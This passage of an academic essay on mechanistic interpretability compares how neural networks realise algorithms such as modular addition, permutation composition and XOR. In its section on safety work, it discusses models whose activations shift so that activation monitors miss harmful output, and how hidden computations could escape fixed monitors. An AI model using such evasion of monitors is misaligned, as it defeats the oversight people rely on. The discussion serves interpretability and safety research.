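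The example also fits Shapiro's dilemma, because the two networks are not "differently the same" on either kind of input. On inputs of 0s and 1s, the value of w matters no more than the metal of a corkscrew. On other inputs, it changes what the network does, so the two networks no longer have the same function.

A different design for the first pair does better. Keep h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), but replace h₂ with two neurons that simply copy x₁ and x₂. The next layer can then work out the difference as

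|x₁ − x₂| = 2h₁ − x₁ + x₂.

With the rest of the network unchanged, the new design gives the same output as the original for every input between 0 and 1. But no relabelling turns one design into the other, because the new design's hidden layer still distinguishes (1, 1) from (0, 0) and the original's doesn't. The claim that the first hidden layer stores x₁ is true of the new design but false of the original.

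Comparing the two designs shows which generalizations carry over. Switching off h₁ on the input 1, 0, 1, 1 changed the original network's answer to "yes". In the new design, h₁ computes the same thing, but switching it off leaves the answer at "no" because the next layer then calculates the difference as −1. If we instead give all the first pair's neurons the values they have on a matching pair, both networks answer "yes". If we do that on every input, both make mistakes on exactly the eight inputs whose first pair differs.

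Kim is therefore right that evidence about particular neurons may not transfer, but predictions about the algorithm's own variables do. Those predictions follow from what it means to run the algorithm, so Shapiro might call them dull. They are still useful, because checking a sample of swaps in a new network supports conclusions about untested swaps. But the evidence that the new network runs the algorithm has to come from that network. The two designs make the same three comparisons but use different arithmetic for the first. By Bechtel and Mundale's point about detail, they are therefore one algorithm or two depending on how finely we describe them.

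### What separately trained networks share

One response to this variety is to study what different networks have in common. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for "algorithmic cores", small subspaces of a layer's activations that are necessary and sufficient for a task. The method ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them and how strongly that variation affects the output. Schiffman then keeps only the top directions to test whether they are sufficient, and removes only those directions to test whether they are necessary.

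| Task | Networks | Dimensions in core | Score with core only | Score without core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next of four symbols | 3 one-layer transformers | 3 of 64 | 0.748 | 0.24 to 0.26 |
| Match a verb to its subject | 6 language models | 1 | 0.91 or more | 0.25 or less |
| Name the person who receives something | the same 6 | 16 to 143, at two places | above 0.99 | 0.53 to 0.69 |

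The scores for the symbol task are accuracies, where 0.25 is chance and 0.75 is the best possible. The other scores are the probability that the model correctly ranks two prompts with opposite answers, so 0.5 is chance.

In the symbol task, each symbol repeats with probability 0.75 and is otherwise followed by the next in a cycle. The three networks had almost unrelated weights, and their cores were nearly perpendicular, at angles of 76 to 89 degrees. But the cores carried nearly the same information. After the best linear matching, the three pairs of coordinates had correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and at least 0.927. The first two are weaker evidence of this than the third, because in a later check with twelve networks even random subspaces reached 0.89 and 0.65. The third correlation distinguished cores from random subspaces better, at 0.95 for cores and 0.16 for random subspaces.

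Schiffman also fitted a linear rule to how each core's coordinates change from one symbol to the next. The rule's eigenvalues were almost exactly those of the process that generated the sequences, which Schiffman takes as a sign that the networks represent that process's dynamics. However, the coordinates change because the network reads the next real symbol, and a subspace that only recorded the current symbol would give the same eigenvalues. The result shows that all three networks keep track of what the task requires, but not that they calculate their predictions in the same way.

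In Schiffman's experiments, three two-layer transformers learned modular addition, which is like adding on a clock face, in this case one with 53 positions. The linear rules fitted to their cores were all rotations, as in the "Clock" account of this task, but the networks used different rotations and different numbers of them.

With continued weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores also grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks came close to using all 26 possible rotations, although one is enough in principle. Spreading the work across more rotations reduces this penalty. If four equally useful rotations at strength ¼ can replace one at strength 1, the sum of the squared strengths falls from 1 to ¼. A single network can therefore contain many realizations of the same step.

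The six language models range from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and come from four families. In each, Schiffman found a single direction in the activations that controls whether the model chooses a singular or plural verb. Reversing it after "The key next to the cabinets" reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. Removing the direction made the models do worse than chance, so the remaining activations probably still carry some information about number, but it favors the wrong verb form.

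That finding concerns one variable, but an algorithm also has steps, and the last task has two. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to detect that "John" is repeated and then output "Mary". Schiffman found one core at the repeated name and another at the final word, and fitted a linear map from the first to the second. After a swap at the repeated name, a model's own map predicted 77% of the change at the final word. A map taken from another model predicted 60% after the two models' activations were matched up, and none when the matching was shuffled. This is the study's best evidence for a shared algorithm, because the relation between the two steps transfers between models.

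### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

Sun and Toneva ask how to tell whether two networks share an algorithm when the algorithm is unknown. In their terms, an interpretation is an algorithmic description with a stated set of variables, and an implementation is a network that the interpretation correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. This definition accommodates multiple realizability by comparing families of networks instead of individual ones.

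The definition of equivalence has to include the variables. Sun and Toneva prove that without them, two networks are equivalent whenever they give the same outputs. If networks only had to match at some level of description, any two that agree on every input in a task would qualify, because we can describe each with a single variable that goes straight from input to output, and those two descriptions are identical. By this standard, the three comparisons would be equivalent to the false algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃.

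Looking for a common implementation doesn't help either, because one can always build a larger network that runs both originals side by side and averages their outputs. Both originals are then correct descriptions of the larger network. The proof also shows that if each network has at least one unused variable, an unrestricted map can translate all the states of one into states of the other. Sun and Toneva therefore accept non-unique interpretations in order to have a meaningful comparison.

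They also introduce a practical test called Congruity. It makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether the hidden activations of a variant of network A are more like A's or B's. It measures similarity by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. If A and B share an interpretation, a variant of one should be closer to the other about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If variants are always closer to their own original, the score is 0.

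To test Congruity on known cases, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, for example by looking for alternating odd and even numbers. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. The researchers compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

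Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so it also detected partial similarity. However, the test was favourable because the researchers trained all 100 variants to respond to interventions as one compiled original did, which may have made them more alike than networks that find the same algorithm independently.

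For pretrained models, Sun and Toneva used the same "John and Mary" task as Schiffman. Earlier studies of circuits had concluded that GPT-2 Small and Medium solve it one way and the Pythia models another. They made ten variants of each model and compared their activations on 200 sentences. Average Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, compared with 0.13 between families. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers don't know why.

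These results agree with the circuit studies, but models in a family share their training data and general design, and that alone could make their activations similar. A better control would be two models from one family that are known to use different algorithms. Sun and Toneva hope that interpreting a small model could replace interpreting a large one, but that would require ruling out shared data and design as the cause of the similarity. They also compared GPT-2's ordinary text prediction with its labelling of words by part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 overall and higher when the next token was a full stop or a closing bracket, where grammar matters more than meaning.

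According to their theory, the less an interpretation specifies, the more its implementations can differ, and the less one can conclude from similar activations. In practice, the level at which Congruity compares two networks depends entirely on which changes the researcher makes to produce the variants.

This may be why Schiffman finds one mechanism across six models, while Sun and Toneva find two across GPT-2 and Pythia. Schiffman looks only at activations that matter for the answer, at two places in the sentence, while Congruity compares hidden activations more broadly. None of Schiffman's six models is a Pythia model, so the two findings may not conflict. Extracting cores from Pythia would help settle whether they do.

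### Whether variety limits safety work

Some AI safety researchers think that multiple realizability limits how much causal explanations of networks can contribute to safety. Such explanations divide a network into parts and describe what each part does, so that people can predict and control the whole. These researchers argue that if a network can produce the same behaviour through many different internal states, knowing one of them gives little control over the behaviour. They cite experiments in which models kept producing harmful output while their activations changed enough that monitors failed to detect it.

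McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed layers from a language model while it was recalling facts, and found that later layers typically restored about 70% of the original output. This effect, called self-repair, occurred even though the model's training hadn't included randomly disabling parts of it, which would have made backups more likely to develop.

Self-repair is a serious problem for anyone who concludes that a part does nothing because removing it has little effect. Redundancy makes a causal explanation longer and harder to find, but it doesn't rule one out, because a backup route is itself a mechanism. McGrath and colleagues found the backup route by intervening on the network. Schiffman found something similar in the "John and Mary" task, where removing a core at the final word alone left the behaviour largely intact, but removing cores at both places brought it close to chance.

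The evidence about monitors is harder to answer. A monitor that has learned to recognise one pattern of activations may miss a different realization of the same computation, just as someone who has only seen jadeite may not recognise nephrite as jade. Shared cores offer some hope, since monitors could track those instead. However, Schiffman found them in models that were not under pressure to hide their computations, and a core that recurs under ordinary training might not survive that pressure. Whittington and Dorrell's constraints have the same limitation, because they describe the most efficient solutions and an attacker may accept a less efficient one.

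Kim's local reductions suggest a more modest approach of explaining one network at a time and repeating the tests whenever its weights or the kind of input change. An explanation can be faithful to a network on the tested inputs and interventions without covering states that an attacker could push the network into. Multiple realizability is therefore a strong argument against relying on a fixed monitor, but a much weaker one against the claim that researchers can explain how a particular network produced a particular output.

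## Modular addition: rival algorithms or one algorithm at different levels

Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by n. With n = 12, it works like a clock face, so 8 + 6 = 2. Small networks learn this task perfectly, and since 2023 researchers have disagreed about whether they all use the same algorithm. The competing accounts include formulas, so we can check which of them conflict and which describe the same computation at different levels of detail.

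A network for this task takes two numbers, a and b, and gives a score to every possible answer c from 0 to n − 1. The highest score decides the answer. The network first replaces each number with an embedding, a list of values that it learned in training. In many trained networks these embeddings form circles, with the number a at the point

(cos θa, sin θa), where θa = 2πka/n.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency, the number of times we go around it when counting from 0 to n. With n = 59 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are next to each other on the circle. With k = 17, neighbours differ by 7, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is two full turns of 59 plus one step. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

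### Adding angles or adding vectors

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined transformers trained to add modulo 113 and concluded that they add the two angles. This account later became known as the Clock. It uses the identities

cos(θa + θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb
sin(θa + θb) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb

to find the point for a + b, and then gives each candidate c the score

Clock: cos(θa + θb − θc).

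The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer. The identities require the network to multiply values from a by values from b. Attention can do this because it multiplies what it passes along by weights that depend on the input.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a transformer whose attention always gives both inputs the same weight, so it can't multiply them in this way. It learned the task anyway. They concluded that it adds the embeddings themselves, as vectors:

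(cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb).

This vector lies on the line through the centre at the angle (θa + θb)/2, and its length is 2|cos((θa − θb)/2)|. With n = 59 and k = 1, the inputs 3 and 8 sum to 11, and their vector is 5.5 steps around from 0. The inputs 30 and 40 also sum to 11 modulo 59, but their vector is 35 steps around, half a turn from the first. For all pairs with the same answer, the vectors fall on one line, so the network has to identify the line and ignore which side of the centre the vector is on. The lines cut the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Pizza.

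To ignore the side, the network needs an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute, as h₁ and h₂ do in the small network. It also needs to double the angle, because the vector has only half of θa + θb. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t, so a few absolute values achieve this roughly. The resulting score is

Pizza: |cos((θa − θb)/2)| × cos(θa + θb − θc).

The extra factor is half the length of the summed vector. It is the algorithm's weak point because the vectors for a and b nearly cancel when a and b are almost opposite on the circle. The table shows the summed vector's length for two pairs of inputs, first at frequency 1 and then at the three main frequencies in Zhong and colleagues' network.

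| Inputs | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 17 | k = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 1.93 | 1.40 | 0.37 | 1.32 |
| 3 and 32 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

At frequency 1, the correct answer for 3 and 32 scores only 0.00015 higher than the next number, so very little noise can reverse their order. For 3 and 8 the lead is 0.0055. No single circle works well for every pair, but a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. A Clock with only frequency 1 would also benefit from more frequencies, because its lead would be small for every pair, at 0.0057.

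### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to compare this fixed-attention network with one that had ordinary attention, both trained with n = 59. Gradient symmetricity compares the effect of a small change to the first embedding with the effect of the same change to the second. The effects should be equal in the Pizza, where only the sum of the embeddings matters, but in the Clock the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is the typical variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the variation among all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza, where the score depends on that difference.

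| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also removed all but one circle from each network's embeddings. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for certain differences between a and b. The other network also lost accuracy, but its errors didn't depend on that difference.

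Finally, they fitted both formulas to the scores of the fixed-attention network after isolating each circle. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share the factor cos(θa + θb − θc), the Clock formula would explain 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly. The results are therefore good evidence that the network uses the Pizza algorithm, and the 75% figure is no evidence that it also partly uses the Clock.

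When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, the measures switched from Pizza-like to Clock-like values, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. Some networks may use both algorithms, on different circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small design changes can lead networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms from the same training data.

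That conclusion applies to only some of the networks. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers met their strict criterion for circles, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular structure "a robust empirical regularity" across studies. In other networks the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves. Some of these curves resembled Lissajous figures, which combine waves of different frequencies, so those networks may be more like the circular ones than they look.

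### A template that covers both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The original theorem recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose n is 91, or 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10. Each list is a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers with the same remainder. This method needs an n with suitable factors, so it doesn't work for 59, which is prime.

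McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. The circles in Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention network show how this works. For the answer 11, the nearest numbers on each circle, two on either side, are:

| Frequency | Numbers around 11 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 30, 50, **11**, 31, 51 |
| 17 | 56, 4, **11**, 18, 25 |
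| 44 | 3, 7, **11**, 15, 19 |

Each circle leaves several candidates, but only 11 is on all three lists. Real neurons produce graded scores instead of lists, with higher scores for nearby numbers, and the network adds these scores together.

In this account, a typical neuron receives one cosine wave that depends on a and another that depends on b. It responds most strongly when both waves peak, and it raises the scores of answers near the sum of the two peak positions. For example, a neuron with frequency 1 whose waves both peak at 5 responds strongly to 3 and 8, but it raises the score of 10 more than that of the correct answer, 11, so other neurons have to correct the error. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in two-layer networks such errors cancel, as in a majority vote, if the peak positions are spread evenly around the circle.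 *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same kind of neuron, with one frequency and an output aligned with the sum of its inputs, for a generalised version of the task.

McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer leads every other by more than δm, as long as

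m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.6, so five frequencies are enough. With n = 5,900 it is 8.4, so nine are enough. The number needed grows with the logarithm of n, written O(log n), and so did the number that trained networks learned. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns every frequency up to n/2. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

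The best evidence for the account comes from a test on networks with one to four layers. Replacing the inputs of neurons with cosine waves fitted to them usually left accuracy intact. In transformers, the fits for neurons after the first layer also needed waves that depend on a + b. When n was 66, a composite number, networks of every design tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

Their theorem linking neurons to approximate cosets adds less support because, by their own account, any neuron that follows a wave satisfies it. The findings that neurons follow waves at all and that a few frequencies are enough, by contrast, could have turned out otherwise.

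### The level of the template

McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of links. Breadth-first search is the same method whatever format a program uses to store its list of places to visit. In an appendix, they also place the template at Marr's computational level, but still call it an algorithm.

Placing the template at the computational level doesn't fit Marr's definition. That level describes what a network computes, which is (a + b) mod n for every network that solves the task, including one that memorises a table, so agreement there would be trivial. The template specifies a procedure: represent the numbers at several frequencies, find the neighbourhood of the answer at each one, and combine the results. It is therefore an algorithm, described in less detail than the Clock or the Pizza.

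The template leaves out how the network gets from a and b to the neighbourhood of a + b. The Clock does this by multiplying, and the Pizza by adding vectors and taking absolute values. Both fit the template, so a network using either one would support it. But the template's success doesn't show that any network uses the Clock, or that the Clock and the Pizza are the same below the level the template describes.

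### Discs, tori and the missing Clock

An overlapping group of researchers took up that lower level directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, asked what shape the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention form. They assumed that a neuron's input is

cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are shifts that set the neuron's preferred positions for a and b. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the input can be rewritten as

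(cos θa + cos θb) cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) sin φ.

The shifts differ from neuron to neuron, but a and b appear only in the two brackets, which are the coordinates of the Pizza's summed vector. The inputs to all the neurons at one frequency therefore depend on a and b only through a point in a disc. If the shifts are independent, the inputs instead depend on four numbers, cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. These describe a torus, the surface of a ring, with one circle for each input. Adding the two cosines and the two sines turns the torus into the disc. Under these assumptions, the Clock's point at θa + θb can't occur, because it requires products of values from a and b and the neurons receive only sums.

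The researchers then examined the two models that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In each model, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons at one frequency, and both models showed the same disc. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of their sum, had a torus.

They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. By a standard measure of the distance between distributions, networks with fixed attention were about 0.03 from those with ordinary attention, and both were at least 0.17 from networks that received the embeddings side by side. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

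The measured shapes and McCracken and colleagues' replacement test are strong evidence that the original description of the Clock was wrong about most of what the neurons receive. The replacement test also covered transformers with ordinary attention. The theorem alone doesn't show that the description was wrong, because its assumption that neurons receive only sums already rules out products.

However, the claim that the Clock never occurs is too strong. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also receive a wave that depends on a + b, which is what the Clock's multiplication produces. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe this as attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. Gradient symmetricity still separates the two designs fairly well, although there are exceptions. If the ordinary network relied on the disc alone, removing all but one circle should have made it fail on nearly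 opposite inputs, as the fixed-attention network did, but Zhong and colleagues found no such pattern. The neurons that receive the a + b wave may be the reason, and removing only those neurons would test this.

Later work hasn't settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, presents the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms but also cites the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as a framework that unifies them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared networks that learned addition modulo 31 under different learning rules. The similarity between hidden layers was 0.69 for networks trained under two of these rules, and 0.57 for networks that shared the reference rule and differed only in their random starting point. Changing the rule therefore didn't make the networks less alike than changing the starting point did, though one rule spread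 the computation over more frequencies.

Earlier researchers reported that networks use all frequencies for multiplication and only a few for addition, which suggested two different algorithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes the apparent difference to the order in which those researchers listed the numbers. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if we write each nonzero number as a power of a suitable base and add the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Listing the numbers by exponent only changes the coordinates, as the rotation did for the network whose neurons mixed two inputs, so it leaves out no detail, unlike the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

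### Multiplying matrices or comparing places

A similar dispute concerns a network that combines permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of items. Five items have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as carrying out one after the other. The order matters, unlike in addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for this and for every other finite group, the general kind of structure to which both permutations and modular addition belong. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. The algorithm has three steps:

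1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate c the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, the trace is 2cos(θa + θb − θc), and the algorithm is the Clock. For permutations of five items, the simplest matrix is a five-by-five grid of 0s and 1s that records where each item goes. The trace then counts the items that ab and c send to the same place, which is 5 for the correct answer and at most 3 for any other answer. The networks mostly used a four-by-four version called the standard representation, whose trace is 1 lower.

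Chughtai and colleagues found that this representation, together with a simpler one that records only whether a permutation is odd or even, explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's scores, and that removing the rest did no harm. They also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the hidden neurons. When they removed the directions that carry ρ(ab) in the standard representation, the loss, a measure of error, rose from 0.000002 to 7.55, but removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

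Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each permutation's contribution to a neuron often took one of only a few distinct values, and that permutations with the same value formed a coset. For example, all the permutations that move item 1 to place 5 form a coset.

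One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether the combined permutation sends item 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves item 1 to an intermediate place, and the second moves it on from there. The neuron in effect labels the five intermediate places 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the label of the place to which the first permutation sends item 1, and subtracts the label of the place from which the second permutation fills place 5. If the two places are the same, the labels cancel and the neuron stays off. If they differ, a positive result turns the neuron on, while ReLU cuts a negative one to zero. A partner neuron with the signs reversed turns on in the negative cases. The small network compares x₁ with x₂ in the same way.

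Stander and colleagues trained 128 such networks on permutations of five items. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that didn't fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. They predicted that reversing the signs of both permutations' contributions would swap the roles of the partner neurons without hurting accuracy, and that reversing only one sign would stop the labels from cancelling. Accuracy stayed at 100% in the first case and fell to zero in the second. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value, which lets a single neuron detect both kinds of mismatch, reduced the loss. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except for the odd-or-even representation, where each "matrix" is just 1 or −1.

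Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. Stander and colleagues show that counting the cosets that ab and c share produces scores that correlate with the traces. With five items and five places, this is because both methods count the items that ab and c send to the same place. The recovered matrices also fit both accounts. The answers to "does ab send this item to that place?" are the 25 entries of the five-by-five matrix for ab, and the four-by-four matrix is a fixed linear function of them. A network that computed those answers by comparing places would therefore also contain ρ(ab).

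The accounts differ on how the network gets ρ(ab). Both can be true if step 2 means only that the network gets it somehow. But if step 2 means that the network multiplies the entries of two matrices and adds up the products, it conflicts with the coset account, and Stander and colleagues' results count against it.

### Proofs of accuracy as a test

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the dispute with compact proofs, a method from Jason Gross and colleagues (2024). The idea is that a good explanation should make it easier to prove that a network is accurate. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only lower the guaranteed accuracy or waste time.

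Without an explanation, the program can run the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations, which gives the exact accuracy but saves no work. With one, it proceeds in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much its correct answer beats the others.
3. Calculate how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3.

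The real network must be right on every input counted in the last step.

Wu and colleagues also offered a new explanation. Every network they examined had both properties that the earlier researchers had reported: its neurons used single representations and took constant values on cosets. Neither property explains how the neurons work together. In the new account, a standard circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 combinations of item and place, and all of them use the same labels for the intermediate places. The idealised network therefore treats every input alike, so a single run is enough to check it.

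They applied the proofs to 100 networks trained on permutations of five items.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |
| New explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The 50.4% is an average of very different results. The new explanation guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for most of the others. Many of these failures could be traced to causes such as labels that varied between neurons or missing combinations. Among the 55 networks without either fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The networks with faults were just as accurate in practice, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown that the explanation was wrong about them.

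Wu and colleagues say that a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation but a low one is only weak evidence against it, so the zero for cosets doesn't show that the coset account is false. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and they acknowledge that theirs may have been too pessimistic. The zero does show that the coset account, as stated, left out too much to predict the scores. For example, many sets of labels cancel in the right cases, but some also leave the sum close to zero in the wrong cases.

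They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions therefore couldn't establish the coset account, even though every prediction had been correct.

The new account also explains one of Chughtai and colleagues' puzzles. Two of the representations have four-by-four matrices, but networks learn the standard one much more often. Wu and colleagues calculate that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

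### What a higher level can settle

In both disputes, the claim about what the network computes held up better than the claim about how it does so. Networks for modular addition do produce scores that depend on θa + θb − θc, and networks for permutations do contain ρ(ab), whether they get there by multiplying or by comparing and taking absolute values. The Clock and the matrix algorithm are therefore still correct if they are read only as descriptions of these results.

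But the original claims were more specific. The Clock was supposed to multiply in the attention layer, and the matrix algorithm was supposed to multiply matrices in the hidden layer. Moving up a level replaces each claim with a weaker one that the evidence supports, but it doesn't make the original claims true. McCracken and colleagues are right that the Clock and the Pizza are compatible with one template, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results suggest that the Clock is mostly false as an account of what the first layer of neurons receives. Those results concern the level at which Nanda and colleagues described the network's steps, so the shared template doesn't refute them.

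One could test the difference directly by reversing the sign of both coordinates on every circle after the attention layer. In the Pizza, this moves each vector to the opposite side of the centre but leaves it on the same line, so the answer shouldn't change. In the Clock, it turns each point by half a circle, so the correct answer's score drops from 1 to −1 at every frequency and becomes the lowest instead of the highest. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem makes no prediction, because it doesn't specify what the attention layer produces.

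## Incompatible explanations of one network at the same level

The Clock and the template that covers it describe modular addition at different levels of detail, so both can be true of one network. Explanations at the same level are harder to reconcile. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. If they don't, the explanation is non-identifiable. The term comes from statistics, where it describes a quantity that the data can't determine under the stated assumptions.

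Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as an algorithm and the place in the network that carries it out. They accept that explanations can coexist if their goals differ or if they simplify the network in different ways, for example by describing it at different levels. Two explanations with the same goal and way of simplifying are incompatible if they differ in the algorithm or its place in the network. By this definition, the small network's three comparisons are compatible with its weights but not with the false algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃. However, the definition concerns what explanations posit, so two of them can count as incompatible even if they predict the same result for every experiment.

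### Thousands of explanations of one logic gate

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two inputs and two small hidden layers, so they could check candidate explanations exhaustively. Their main test case was exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Each branch of the small network computes this function for its own pair of inputs. Méloux and colleagues used two search strategies.

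The circuit-first strategy is to find a part of the network that works alone and then determine what each neuron in it does. The researchers removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept the perfect circuits, which still answered every input correctly. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for thresholds that divide its activations into 0 and 1 so that the neuron acts as a logic gate. One network with three neurons in each hidden layer had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each and 45,543 in total.

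The algorithm-first strategy starts with a formula for XOR and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. A placement of those steps counts as perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. In the same network, the researchers tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect placements, with some for each formula. That count leaves out any placement included in another.

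The counts rise steeply with the size of the network:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median, circuit first | Median, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. The circuit-first counts are too low, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four gates. The counts presumably fell because a network that computes more gates has fewer unused parts.

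Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers, which had three neurons each before the output, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Each of these can be joined to all of the earlier layers, so the full network has at least as many. But the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks, so this is limited evidence about large networks.

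### How many of them disagree

The small network is an example of how one network can have many perfect circuits. Its neurons g₃ and g₄ don't affect the answer on any of the sixteen inputs, and each receives two connections. For each neuron we can keep both connections, either one or neither, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 circuits that are right on every input. These are hardly sixteen different accounts of how the network reaches its answers, since they differ only in connections that don't affect those answers. If a circuit must match the network's exact output, only the complete circuit passes.

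Formulas can multiply in the same way. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found perfect placements for four. Two of them are:

- not (A and B), and (A or B)
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

The first formula means "at least one, but not both", and the second means "neither both nor none". Their steps are in the same neurons, but a neuron that stores "not both" under one formula stores "both" under the other. The two formulas therefore differ only in which state of the neuron they call 1, and we could not distinguish them by any intervention. The other two formulas add a redundant check that at least one input is 1. All four are therefore versions of a single algorithm, and the twelve placements listed for them reduce to six if we ignore which state is called 1.

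"A without B, or B without A" is a real alternative because it computes the same function but needs different information. Its steps give the same results for 0, 0 and 1, 1, while "at least one" has to distinguish those inputs. The small network's first branch computes "A without B, or B without A". We can tell the two algorithms apart here because the branch's neurons h₁ and h₂ are both 0 whenever the inputs match, so no rule could recover "at least one" from them.

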